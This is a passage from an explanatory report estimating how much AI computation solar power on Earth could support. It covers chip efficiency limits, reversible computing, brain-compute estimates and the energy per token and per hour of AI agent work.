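With panels on 10% of land, about 350 TW would reach the computers. That could power 3.5 million km² of chips running at 0.01 watts per square centimetre, an area nearly a quarter the size of the panels. Chipmakers now use about 8 km² of silicon wafers a year. Patterning the chips would be a bigger obstacle than obtaining the silicon, because their circuits have far finer features than a solar cell, while the panels would contain more silicon than the chips. Cooler chips can be stacked in many layers, which saves floor space but doesn't reduce the amount of circuitry to make.

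Manufacturing also takes energy. Factories today use roughly 1 to 2 kilowatt-hours for each square centimetre of advanced chip. A one-square-centimetre chip running at 0.01 watts would take 11 to 23 years to use that much. If operators replaced their chips every decade, making them would take more energy than running them, so the best speed for a whole planet would be higher than the speed that minimises electricity per operation. Less energy-intensive manufacturing or longer-lasting chips would lower the best speed.

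### Circuits so far

An adiabatic chip needs a power source that can take charge back and return it on the next cycle. Engineers use a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. The Sandia group designed one that combines several frequencies into a trapezoidal wave, which ramps up, holds steady and ramps down. In simulations with a simple load, it lost about 0.2% of its stored energy per cycle, which would cap the saving at around 480-fold. Frank and Edwards said in 2023 that it still needed more detailed simulations and a prototype. The group sent a test chip for manufacture in 2020, and in simulations its circuits lost a few attojoules (10^-18 J) per transistor. Neither the 405-fold saving nor the resonator's performance was measured on hardware.

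Frank has since joined Vaire Computing, a London company founded in 2021. Its first test chip, Ice River, puts reversible logic and a resonator on the same piece of silicon. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the company's results as recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire Computing's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the factor, R, as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle:

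> share recovered = 1 − 1/R

The capacitors therefore recovered 44% of the energy and the adder recovered 29%, which matches the reported saving. Conventional chips double in efficiency every 2.8 years, so they make a 1.41-fold gain in about 17 months. Ice River also uses a 22 nm process, which is far less advanced than the H100's, so it demonstrates the principle but doesn't compete with AI chips.

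Some early reports gave a higher figure. Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI says initial tests show*, reported the company's claim of 50% energy recovery. Clarke, in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, wrote that this number came from simulations of a chip that had not yet arrived. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told Clarke that the team had kept the logic simple to concentrate on the resonator, and that a second chip would aim for competitive power, speed and area.

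Vaire's longer-term target is a 4,000-fold improvement over 10 to 15 years, according to Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology promises to solve the computing industry's energy* (2025). The company plans a mechanical resonator that would recover 99.97% of the energy. By Vaire's formula, that recovery rate gives a factor of about 3,300, compared with 1.41 for the adder. Von Hippel's *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (2025) reports plans for a commercially competitive chip in 2027 or 2028. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proof of concept.

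### Noise, clocks and errors

Reversible computing may be feasible because no known law requires a chip to turn the energy in its signals into heat, even though each signal must carry many times kT to stand out from thermal noise. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview by the AI research institute MIRI, DeBenedictis said that many respected scientists considered reversible computing feasible but challenging. He also described a rival theory that every reliable operation must lose 40 to 100 kT, and argued that an experiment could settle the matter.

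Recent evidence counts against that theory. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times Landauer's limit, or about 3.5 kT at its own temperature. A logic circuit with millions of gates would be a much harder test than this single bit.

Noise remains a problem for the most optimistic projections. Frank and Edwards's 2,400-fold gain assumes that noise isn't yet a limit when a transistor's channel holds only about 27 kT of energy. A chip the size of an H100 needs a barrier of about 44 kT to keep errors down to one a second. Errors are also a bigger problem in a reversible computer, because running a corrupted calculation backwards doesn't return the memory to its blank state.

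Correcting errors needn't use much energy. Lloyd puts the minimum at kT ln 2 for each erroneous bit, so a computer that makes one error in a billion operations would need, on average, a billionth of that per operation. The extra circuits and steps needed to find the errors are a larger burden.

Clocking looks harder, because in an adiabatic chip the clock is also the power supply, and its smooth wave has to reach every gate at the right moment. Ordinary chips use amplifiers to refresh the clock signal along the way, but these would waste the energy the resonator is meant to save. Quantum Zeitgeist says Ice River uses passive wiring instead, which weakens and distorts the wave over long distances. A large AI chip would have to carry the wave much further. Engineers also lack automated tools for designing such circuits.

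Memory and data movement also limit the benefit. If a chip uses half its energy to move data and adiabatic logic eliminates the other half, total energy use falls only by half. Designers could also charge wires gradually, but they would have to rebuild the memory as well as the arithmetic circuits to cut energy use by a factor of hundreds.

DeBenedictis predicted in 2014 that reversible computing would not be in wide use by 2030, and nothing built since suggests he was wrong. He told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still faced a challenge.

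### Why refrigeration doesn't help

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 4 K (−269 °C) releases only one seventy-fifth as much heat as at 300 K. But a refrigerator has to move that heat to the warm surroundings. If the computer releases heat Q at temperature T_cold, even a perfect refrigerator needs:

> work = Q × (T_warm − T_cold) / T_cold

Adding Q to the refrigerator's work gives a total of Q × T_warm / T_cold. Since Q is kT_cold ln 2 for each bit, the cold temperature cancels and the total is kT_warm ln 2, the same energy the erasure would have needed without the refrigerator. Moving to a colder place does help a little, since surroundings at −50 °C would lower the minimum energy per bit by about a quarter.

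An ideal refrigerator would use 74 watts to remove one watt of heat at 4 K, while large helium plants use roughly 300. At that rate, the million-fold advantage over today's chips claimed for Amir's superconducting bit would shrink to about 3,300-fold. That would still be a large gain, and it is possible because cold can reduce leakage and let superconducting wires carry current without resistance. Cooling can therefore bring a real device closer to Landauer's limit, but it can't lower the limit for a computer on Earth.

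### The quantum speed limit

Reversible computers still have a maximum speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest state, needs at least this long to change into a fully distinguishable state:

> t = πħ / 2E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The energy in the formula is the energy a computer contains, which it doesn't have to use up. One joule allows up to 6 × 10^33 simple operations per second for as long as the computer holds it.

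A gate that switches in a billionth of a second needs only 1.7 × 10^-25 J, about 17,000 times less than Landauer's limit (kT ln 2) at room temperature. Adiabatic chips would switch more slowly and need even less. The quantum requirement exceeds Landauer's limit only for gates that switch in less than about 58 femtoseconds (58 × 10^-15 s).

Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that converts all its mass into energy for computing, and found a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory would be at nearly 600 million kelvins. Even with one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

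## What is the total?

After losses, solar panels could deliver between 30 and 14,000 TW to computers, depending on how much of the planet they cover. The total computation is this power multiplied by the number of operations a chip performs per joule. The table shows the total in FLOP/s for the four capture cases and three chip efficiencies, assuming computers get all the electricity. Every total is in FP8, so that a switch to number formats with fewer bits doesn't look like better hardware.

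| Area under panels | Power for computers | H100 (2.8 × 10^12 FP8/J) | CMOS ceiling (1.2 × 10^15 FP8/J) | Landauer's limit (3 × 10^19 FP8/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 30 TW | 8.4 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^28 | 9.0 × 10^32 |
| 10% of land | 350 TW | 9.8 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^34 |
| All land | 3,500 TW | 9.8 × 10^27 | 4.2 × 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^35 |
| Whole surface of Earth | 14,000 TW | 3.9 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^31 | 4.2 × 10^35 |

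The H100 is still a good stand-in for the average AI chip in use. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports estimates from Stanford University's AI Index that the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of 17.1 million H100s by early 2026 and drew 11.8 gigawatts (GW) in late 2025. That is 690 watts per H100 equivalent, close to the 700 watts an H100 draws. If the calculation used Rubin, the newest generation, instead, the first column of totals would be 2.7 times as high.

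The CMOS column uses Ho and colleagues' central estimate, divided by four to convert it from FP4 to FP8 under their square rule. The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction. The last column uses Forethought's figure of 10 erased bits per operation. Its values would be 27 to 1,200 times lower with ordinary logic gates that switch reliably, while a reversible computer could in principle exceed them.

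No existing computer comes near the last column, though the chemistry of living cells uses similarly small amounts of energy per step. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count the making or breaking of a chemical bond in a cell as one operation and put its energy at roughly 0.1 to 1 eV, which is 6 to 56 times Landauer's limit for one bit. They estimate that all life on Earth performs 10^33 to 10^35 such operations per second. That is close to the range of the last column, but breaking a bond accomplishes much less than multiplying two numbers. Single chemical changes can evidently use this little energy, but nobody knows how to build an arithmetic unit out of them.

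### One cell, line by line

The total for H100s powered by panels on 10% of land comes from five steps:

1. Land covers 149 million km², so 10% of it is 1.49 × 10^13 m².
2. At 184 W/m², this area receives 2,740 TW of sunlight.
3. Panels that convert 25% of the light generate about 700 TW.
4. System losses take half of that and leave 350 TW.
5. At 2.8 × 10^12 FP8/J, 350 TW gives 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP/s.

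The same power would run 500 billion H100s at 700 watts each. At $30,000 a chip, they would cost $15 quadrillion, more than a century of the world's present economic output.

Well-run training gets only about a quarter of the rated operations per joule, so the useful total would be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP/s. Some of the shortfall occurs because not all the power reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centres, puts the power drawn by servers and networks at 1.74 times that of the AI chips. The shortfall could be larger for the CMOS column, which leaves out memory.

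### Sharing the electricity

With panels on 10% of land, three different computing shares would give these totals:

| Computing share | Power for computers | Power for everything else | H100 (FP8) | CMOS ceiling (FP8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 TW | 315 TW | 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP/s | 4.2 × 10^28 FLOP/s |
| 30% | 105 TW | 245 TW | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP/s | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP/s |
| 80% | 280 TW | 70 TW | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP/s | 3.4 × 10^29 FLOP/s |

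The totals differ only eightfold, but it is easier to imagine computers taking a high share of the energy when the supply is larger. If computers took 80% of 350 TW, the rest of the economy would still have three and a half times as much energy as humanity uses now. With panels on only 1% of land, an 80% share would leave 6 TW, less than a third of present use, while a 30% share would leave 21 TW, about what people use today.

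Making the processors would take little of the remainder. Manufacturing takes 1 to 2 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre, or 8 to 16 kilowatt-hours for an H100's processor. The chip uses that much electricity in a day of running.

### Which inputs matter most

The baseline is panels on 10% of land, a 30% computing share and chips at the CMOS ceiling, which together give 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP/s in FP8. Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others at baseline.

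| Input | Low value | High value | Total at low value | Total at high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sunlight at the surface | 186 W/m² | 193 W/m² | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.04 |
| Panel efficiency | 22% | 68.7% | 1.1 × 10^29 | 3.5 × 10^29 | 3 |
| Share left after losses | 17% | 67% | 4.3 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^29 | 4 |
| Computing share | 10% | 80% | 4.2 × 10^28 | 3.4 × 10^29 | 8 |
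| Number format | FP16 | FP4 | 3.0 × 10^28 | 4.9 × 10^29 | 16 |
| Area under panels | 1% of land | Whole surface | 1.3 × 10^28 | 4.3 × 10^30 | 340 |
| Chip efficiency | H100 | Landauer's limit | 2.9 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^33 | 10 million |

The area row assumes panels that are 25% efficient. The four capture cases differ slightly more, by a factor of 470, because they combine larger areas with better panels. Chip efficiency varies by seven orders of magnitude. Raising every other input from its low value to its high value at once would increase the total about 550,000-fold, a twentieth of the effect of chip efficiency.

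Most of that range would require hardware other than CMOS. Going from the H100 to Ho and colleagues' ceiling would raise the total about 430-fold, little more than going from 1% of land to the whole planet. If Frank and Edwards are right, chips can become only about ten times as efficient as the H100, and area would matter far more than hardware. But replacing CMOS with something close to Landauer's limit, even with ordinary gates and reliable switching, would raise the total between 9,000-fold and 390,000-fold over the H100, and hardware would then matter more than area.

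People can decide how much area to cover with panels and how much of the electricity to use for computing, but not how efficient chips will become. A treaty that kept panels off farms, forests and the sea would fix the electricity supply to within a small factor, but the total computation would still be uncertain by a factor of hundreds, even if chips continued to use CMOS.

The number format also matters for counting AI systems. Dividing an FP4 total by the FP16 computation one system needs gives a count up to 16 times too large.

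### Handmer's 247 trillion chips

In a 2024 post, Handmer divided all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, about 173,000 TW, by the 700 watts that an H100 draws, and got 247 trillion chips. He multiplied by 60 teraFLOP/s (60 × 10^12 operations per second) per chip to get 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP/s, which he converted into a number of human minds. He said that he was assuming panels over the whole Earth and perfect conversion.

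Sixty teraFLOP/s is close to the H100's rating for general-purpose 32-bit arithmetic. AI models run mainly on the chip's matrix circuits, which Nvidia rates at 989 teraFLOP/s in FP16. At that rate, 247 trillion chips would perform 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, 16 times his total.

Perfect conversion has the opposite effect. The table compares his calculation with the whole-surface case, which accounts for the atmosphere, 30%-efficient panels and system losses.

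| | Handmer | Whole-surface case |
|---|---|---|
| Power for chips | 173,000 TW | 14,000 TW |
| Number of H100s | 247 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Speed of each chip | 60 teraFLOP/s | 989 teraFLOP/s (FP16) |
| Total | 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^28 FLOP/s |

Handmer's figure for power is 12 times too high and his figure for chip speed is 16 times too low. By chance, these errors nearly cancel, so his total is only about a quarter below the corrected one. Correcting just one of them would make the total less accurate.

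The same post gives a more realistic figure for power per unit area. Handmer allowed 20,000 acres (81 km²) for a 1 GW data centre that runs day and night on solar panels and batteries. That is 12 W/m², compared with the 340 W/m² implied by his total for the planet. The panels in the 10% case deliver about 23 W/m² after losses because they are closer together than in his design.

If his solar farm covered Earth's whole surface, it would supply about 6,300 TW. He expected a gigawatt to run roughly a million H100s, so the planet could run 6.3 trillion of them, which would perform 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP/s in FP16. This is less than half of his headline figure, and it is still an overestimate because most of the planet gets less sun than a site a developer would pick.

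Handmer found it hard to imagine chipmakers producing 100 billion H100s. Even in the smallest capture case, with solar panels on 1% of land, sunlight could power 43 billion, nearly half that number.

### Forethought's five orders of magnitude

Forethought estimated how far chip production could grow before it ran out of energy on Earth. It assumed that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power could increase the economy's "energy capture" 3,000-fold. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase in power, which Forethought rounded down to about five orders of magnitude. It counted gains in chip efficiency separately.

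Most of the growth comes from the 3,000-fold increase, and its meaning depends on the starting point. Humanity uses 20 TW of energy in all forms, and 3,000 times that is 60,000 TW. This is nearly two-thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the surface, and more than twice what 30% panels over the whole planet would generate even before losses. People use 3.6 TW as electricity, and 3,000 times that is 10,800 TW, which the panels in the whole-surface case could supply. Electricity is the better starting point because the 100-fold factor is a change in AI's share of electricity.

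The calculation can be repeated for each capture case by dividing its power by 3.6 TW and multiplying by 100:

| Area under panels | Growth in electricity | Growth in power for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 8-fold | 800-fold |
| 10% of land | 97-fold | 10,000-fold |
| All land | 970-fold | 100,000-fold |
| Whole surface of Earth | 3,900-fold | 390,000-fold |

Growth of five orders of magnitude therefore requires panels on all land. Forethought's unrounded figure, 300,000-fold growth, requires panels on most of the ocean as well. If people covered only a tenth of the land, growth would be four orders of magnitude.

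AI developers have also used up some of the 100-fold increase since Forethought made its estimate. In early 2025, Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1–0.3%. By late 2025, AI data centres had reached 29.6 GW, according to a Stanford estimate reported by Business Today. Data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, as Epoch AI notes in its survey of large sites. If the 29.6 GW is capacity, AI data centres consumed 18 to 24 GW on average, or 0.5–0.7% of the world's electricity.

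AI's share would have to grow 15- to 60-fold from there to reach Forethought's final share of 10–30%. In the whole-surface case, AI's power could then grow 60,000- to 240,000-fold from its late-2025 level. Part of the apparent rise in AI's share may come from differences in method, since Forethought started with the electricity use of all data centres and guessed what fraction was for AI. The ceiling hardly changes, because it depends on the final share and the final supply.

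### Compared with the chips already installed

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 FP8 operations per second, so the 17.1 million H100-equivalents of early 2026 had a combined rating of 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, capacity would have reached about 28 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 and 35 million by the end of September. A round figure of 30 million gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP/s in FP8.

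Epoch AI's survey of data centres, which relies on satellite images and permits, fits this figure. The survey covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of power for computers, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold 45% of the world's AI computing capacity. If other sites use power in the same way, the world total is about 34 GW, of which the AI chips would draw 19 GW. That is enough for 28 million H100-equivalents at 690 watts each. The check is only partly independent, because Epoch AI estimates the survey's coverage from its own chip sales data. The estimate also has a wide range, from 30 to 78%.

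Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch AI for a lower number, about 20 million AI chips in data centres in 2026. Some of the difference may come from what each number counts, because Epoch AI's sales figures include chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and don't subtract chips that have gone out of service. Using the lower number would change the comparison below by a factor of 1.5.

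Dividing the first table by 6 × 10^22 FLOP/s shows how many times today's AI computing capacity each case could support:

| Area under panels | H100 | CMOS ceiling | Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 1,400 | 600,000 | 15 billion |
| 10% of land | 16,000 | 7 million | 180 billion |
| All land | 160,000 | 70 million | 1.8 trillion |
| Whole surface of Earth | 650,000 | 280 million | 7 trillion |

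With a computing share of 30%, the smallest value falls from 1,400 to about 420. Sunlight therefore does not constrain the present industry, even if people set aside only 1% of land and chips never improve.

Estimates of present computing depend on chip efficiency as much as estimates of the ceiling do. Lloyd and Reilly put all the world's computers, phones and servers at roughly 10^21 operations per second in 2025, and checked this by multiplying 100 GW of power by 10^10 operations per joule. By early 2026, AI chips alone were rated at more than 30 times that total while drawing about an eighth of the power. Lloyd and Reilly's efficiency figure is nearly 300 times lower than the average for AI chips. The real gap is wider because they count logical operations, which are much smaller steps than FLOPs.

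The newest chips are better at running AI agents than their rated speeds indicate, according to a separate Epoch AI index that takes memory into account. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, reports that *Blackwell* chips made up half of the world's rated computing capacity in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity to run agents. By Epoch AI's model, one GB300, a Blackwell chip, can do eight times as much of this work as an H200, though its advantage in rated speed is much smaller. The index is only a calculation, and when Epoch AI tested it with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

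## How much compute does one human-level AI need?

The human brain runs a human mind on 20 watts, so one way to estimate the compute a human-level AI needs is to work out how much arithmetic would match what a brain does. The other is to measure how much energy today's AI systems use for an hour of skilled work.

### Counting the brain's signals

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can perform. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He did not claim to find the smallest sufficient number. If a bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

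The method he trusted most counts signals between brain cells. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thought each neuron most likely fires an electrical pulse, or spike, 0.1 to 1 times a second. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. In a simple model, working out the effect of one arrival takes about one operation. Carlsmith allowed up to 100, in case the real effect is more complicated:

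> 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

This budget also has to cover learning, chemical signals and cells other than neurons. Carlsmith judged that these would not add much, because most are slower or less precise than spikes. This judgment is the least secure step in the estimate, and not all the experts he consulted agreed with it.

One of his other methods, described in the companion post *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), starts from a program that classifies images with about 10^9 FLOP each. People recognise roughly ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He guessed that this task occupies 0.01–0.1% of the brain, and that fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much computing. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, though he calls the guesses "very made-up", and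 the range is wider if they are off.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, from image classifiers | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication between neurons | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |
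| Landauer's limit at 20 W, with ordinary multipliers | at most 10^19 |

The last row is not a firm upper bound, because the brain doesn't work by multiplying numbers in ordinary circuits. A computer might therefore need more FLOP/s than this to imitate it, though Carlsmith thinks that unlikely. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

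### Why the estimates spread so widely

Much of the spread comes from what people count, which can change the estimate for the same brain by a factor of millions. Lloyd and Reilly count one operation each time a synapse releases a molecule of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries a signal across the synapse, or a receptor binds one. They multiply 10^11 neurons by ten firings a second, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 molecules per synapse, and get 10^19 operations per second. If they count firings instead, they get 10^15 to 10^18, and if they count only the information in those firings, they get a few times 10^12.

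The 10^19 figure is a poor guide to the compute an AI would need, because a program can represent the 10,000 molecules with one number for the signal's strength. Weather models similarly represent air without tracking its molecules.

The level of detail matters even more when the goal is to copy a brain. Carlsmith reports estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation expected to need between 10^18 and 10^25. But these estimates are for reproducing a brain's workings, and an AI only has to do the same tasks. For that purpose, Carlsmith found the arguments for numbers below his range stronger than those for numbers above it. The brain may use more computation than its tasks require, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate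 one another's work, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch.

### A brain's operations per joule

At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, a brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That is about 13 times what Rubin achieves in FP16, and about a sixth of Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit for the same format. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. The last two columns show the power a computer would need if it ran at its full rated speed.

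| Brain estimate | Brain's FLOP/J | Power on H100s (FP16) | Power at the CMOS ceiling (FP16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | 7 W | 0.03 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | 700 W | 3.4 W |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | 70 kW | 340 W |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^19 | 700 MW | 3.4 MW |

If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the H100 is already more energy-efficient than a brain, but if it performs 10^17, no CMOS chip is likely to catch up. The right number format for the comparison is also uncertain. Synapses seem to store strengths with roughly 5 bits of precision, so FP4 or FP8 might be fairer, and the ceiling on CMOS efficiency is four times higher in FP8. Frank and Edwards estimate a much lower ceiling of 2.8 × 10^13 FP8 operations per joule, which would mean conventional chips never quite match a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s.

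### Energy per token

Current AI systems can be measured more directly. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) recorded how much energy the chips used while 86 freely downloadable language models answered benchmark questions. The researchers kept requests queued so that the chips always handled as many at once as they could. Qwen3-235B, one of the larger models, used roughly 3 joules per generated token on a server with eight H100s.

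That figure covers only the AI chips. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that its whole serving system uses about 1.7 times the energy of the active chips, because of ordinary processors, idle spare capacity and cooling. With that overhead, each token takes about 5 joules, so a megawatt produces about 200,000 tokens per second. The 1,200 joules Altman gives for an average query would therefore produce about 240 tokens, which is plausible for a short answer.

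Other estimates fall on both sides of 3 joules:

- *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.37 joules per output token for a model with 120 billion parameters. This implies that the chips run at nearly half of an H100's FP16 rating, which is optimistic for writing text.
- *Position* (2026) compiles figures for models of about 65 billion parameters on H100s. They use about 3.5 joules per token in FP16 and 1.2 with 4-bit weights.
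- *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 0.0001–0.002 watt-hours, or 0.36–7.2 joules.

Newer chips should produce more tokens per joule than the H100. If this output rose only as fast as rated operations per joule, Rubin would produce about 530,000 tokens per second per megawatt. Nvidia claims that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times the H100 generation's output, which would mean as many as 10 million tokens per second per megawatt, though only on workloads like the test Nvidia chose.

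Long jobs use more energy per token. Yang and Armour let some models write up to 128,000 tokens and found that the last tokens took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as the early ones. The chip has to keep a growing record of the text so far, which fills its memory and leaves room for fewer requests at a time.

Yang and Armour also measured energy per correct answer on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Among models that scored above 80%, the chips used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. Students have three hours to solve 15 problems, and a brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. A student who solves 12 problems therefore uses 5 watt-hours per correct answer, well within the chips' range. Language models are unusually good at competition mathematics, so this comparison is weak evidence about jobs such as running a laboratory or managing people.

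### An hour of skilled work

The energy needed per AI worker depends on the energy per token and the number of tokens an AI agent uses to do an hour of a person's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives 100,000 to 1 million tokens for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model when the article appeared in 2025. The range comes from software tasks that METR, which tests AI systems, uses to compare AI with human professionals. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 30,000 tokens an hour, so GPT-5 used about 3 to 33 times as many tokens as there are in an hour of a person's thoughts.

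*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 57.6 million output tokens for a 160-hour working month. That is 360,000 an hour, or a steady 100 per second, and it falls near the middle of Epoch AI's range on a logarithmic scale. With Yang and Armour's energy per token and Google's overhead, the power for one continuously running AI worker is:

> 100 tokens/s × 3 J × 1.7 ≈ 510 W

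| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per hour of work | 100,000 | 360,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Energy per token at the chips | 0.37 J | 3 J | 7.2 J |
| Overhead | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Power per worker | 17 W | 510 W | 3,400 W |

The central figure combines one model's energy per token with the token counts of other models. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion. A GPT-5 token may therefore well take more than 3 joules.

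Two rougher estimates land in the same range. caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, a newsletter article, puts an hour of expert work at half an hour on an H100, which is 350 watts for the chip and about 600 with overhead. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works backwards from prices:

1. An eight-hour workday takes about 12 million tokens.
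2. At $1.40 per million, they sell for about $17.
3. Delivering them costs 60% of that, or $10.
4. Electricity is 12% of the delivery cost, or $1.20.
5. At $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, $1.20 buys 20 kilowatt-hours, or 2.5 kW over eight hours.

The token count is much higher than in the 510-watt example because it includes everything the agent reads. It comes from SemiAnalysis examples in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 built financial models and charts. Most of the tokens were text the system had already processed and stored, which needs little new computation. But the price method implies 6 joules for each of these tokens, twice what Yang and Armour measured for newly written ones, so 2.5 kW is probably too high for this kind of work unless Opus uses far more energy per token.

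All these figures apply to tasks that AI systems can already finish. Harder work may take many more tokens, because an agent must check results, recover from mistakes and keep track of a long project. According to the forum post, it could take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens per workday. At 100 million, the post's method gives about 21 kW.

A person's brain uses 20 watts, including at night and on weekends. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports a review which found that demanding mental tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest. Dividing a full week's energy use by 40 working hours gives 84 watt-hours per hour worked for the brain, and 420 for the whole body, which uses 100 watts. An AI worker at 510 watts therefore uses about as much energy per hour of work as a human body does. The human figure excludes the energy used by the person's house,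 car and office.

### Fewer operations but more watts

The same AI worker seems to need far fewer FLOP/s than a brain. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day for its users, enough for a median of 7 million digital workers with eight-hour days. That is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker, a twentieth of Carlsmith's central figure. Epoch AI notes that dividing OpenAI's compute by 10^15 FLOP/s would give only about 100,000 workers. It calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its numbers give a ratio of 70, and much of that is because a brain-equivalent runs 24 hours a day instead of eight.

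At an H100's full FP16 rating, 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s would take only 36 watts. The worked example gives 510 watts because chips that generate text perform far fewer operations than they are rated for. Qwen3-235B needs about 44 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter. At 3 joules per token, that is 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP/J, or about 1% of the rating, not counting the operations needed to read the prompt. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips reach 5 to 30% of their rating.

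Dividing a planet's rated FLOP/s by 5 × 10^13 therefore gives many more AI workers than dividing its power in watts by 510. The count based on watts describes present systems better, while the one based on FLOP/s shows what they might achieve if engineers removed the delays in memory.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit for a computer of its size. If he is right, no conventional hardware, however improved, could run a brain-like mind on much less than a watt.

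He first calculates that a reliable bit takes about 1 eV, roughly 50 times Landauer's limit, or 0.1 eV if a 1% error rate is acceptable. He then assumes that a signal loses 0.1 to 1 eV for every nanometre of wire it travels. Brains consist largely of wiring, and by his figures the wiring alone uses 0.1 to 1 watt.

Synapses add a similar amount. Cannell treats each one as an analogue multiplier whose result is represented by the number of charged particles that cross it. Random variation matters less when more particles cross, and he calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them. For the whole brain, this comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts in total, so there is little room to reduce its energy use.

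*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step of Cannell's argument. It argues that a machine could in principle recover nearly all the energy used to make a bit reliable. It also argues that moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any, and that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. The post puts Cannell's energy estimate for one 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 eV and the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one at less than 0.32 eV.

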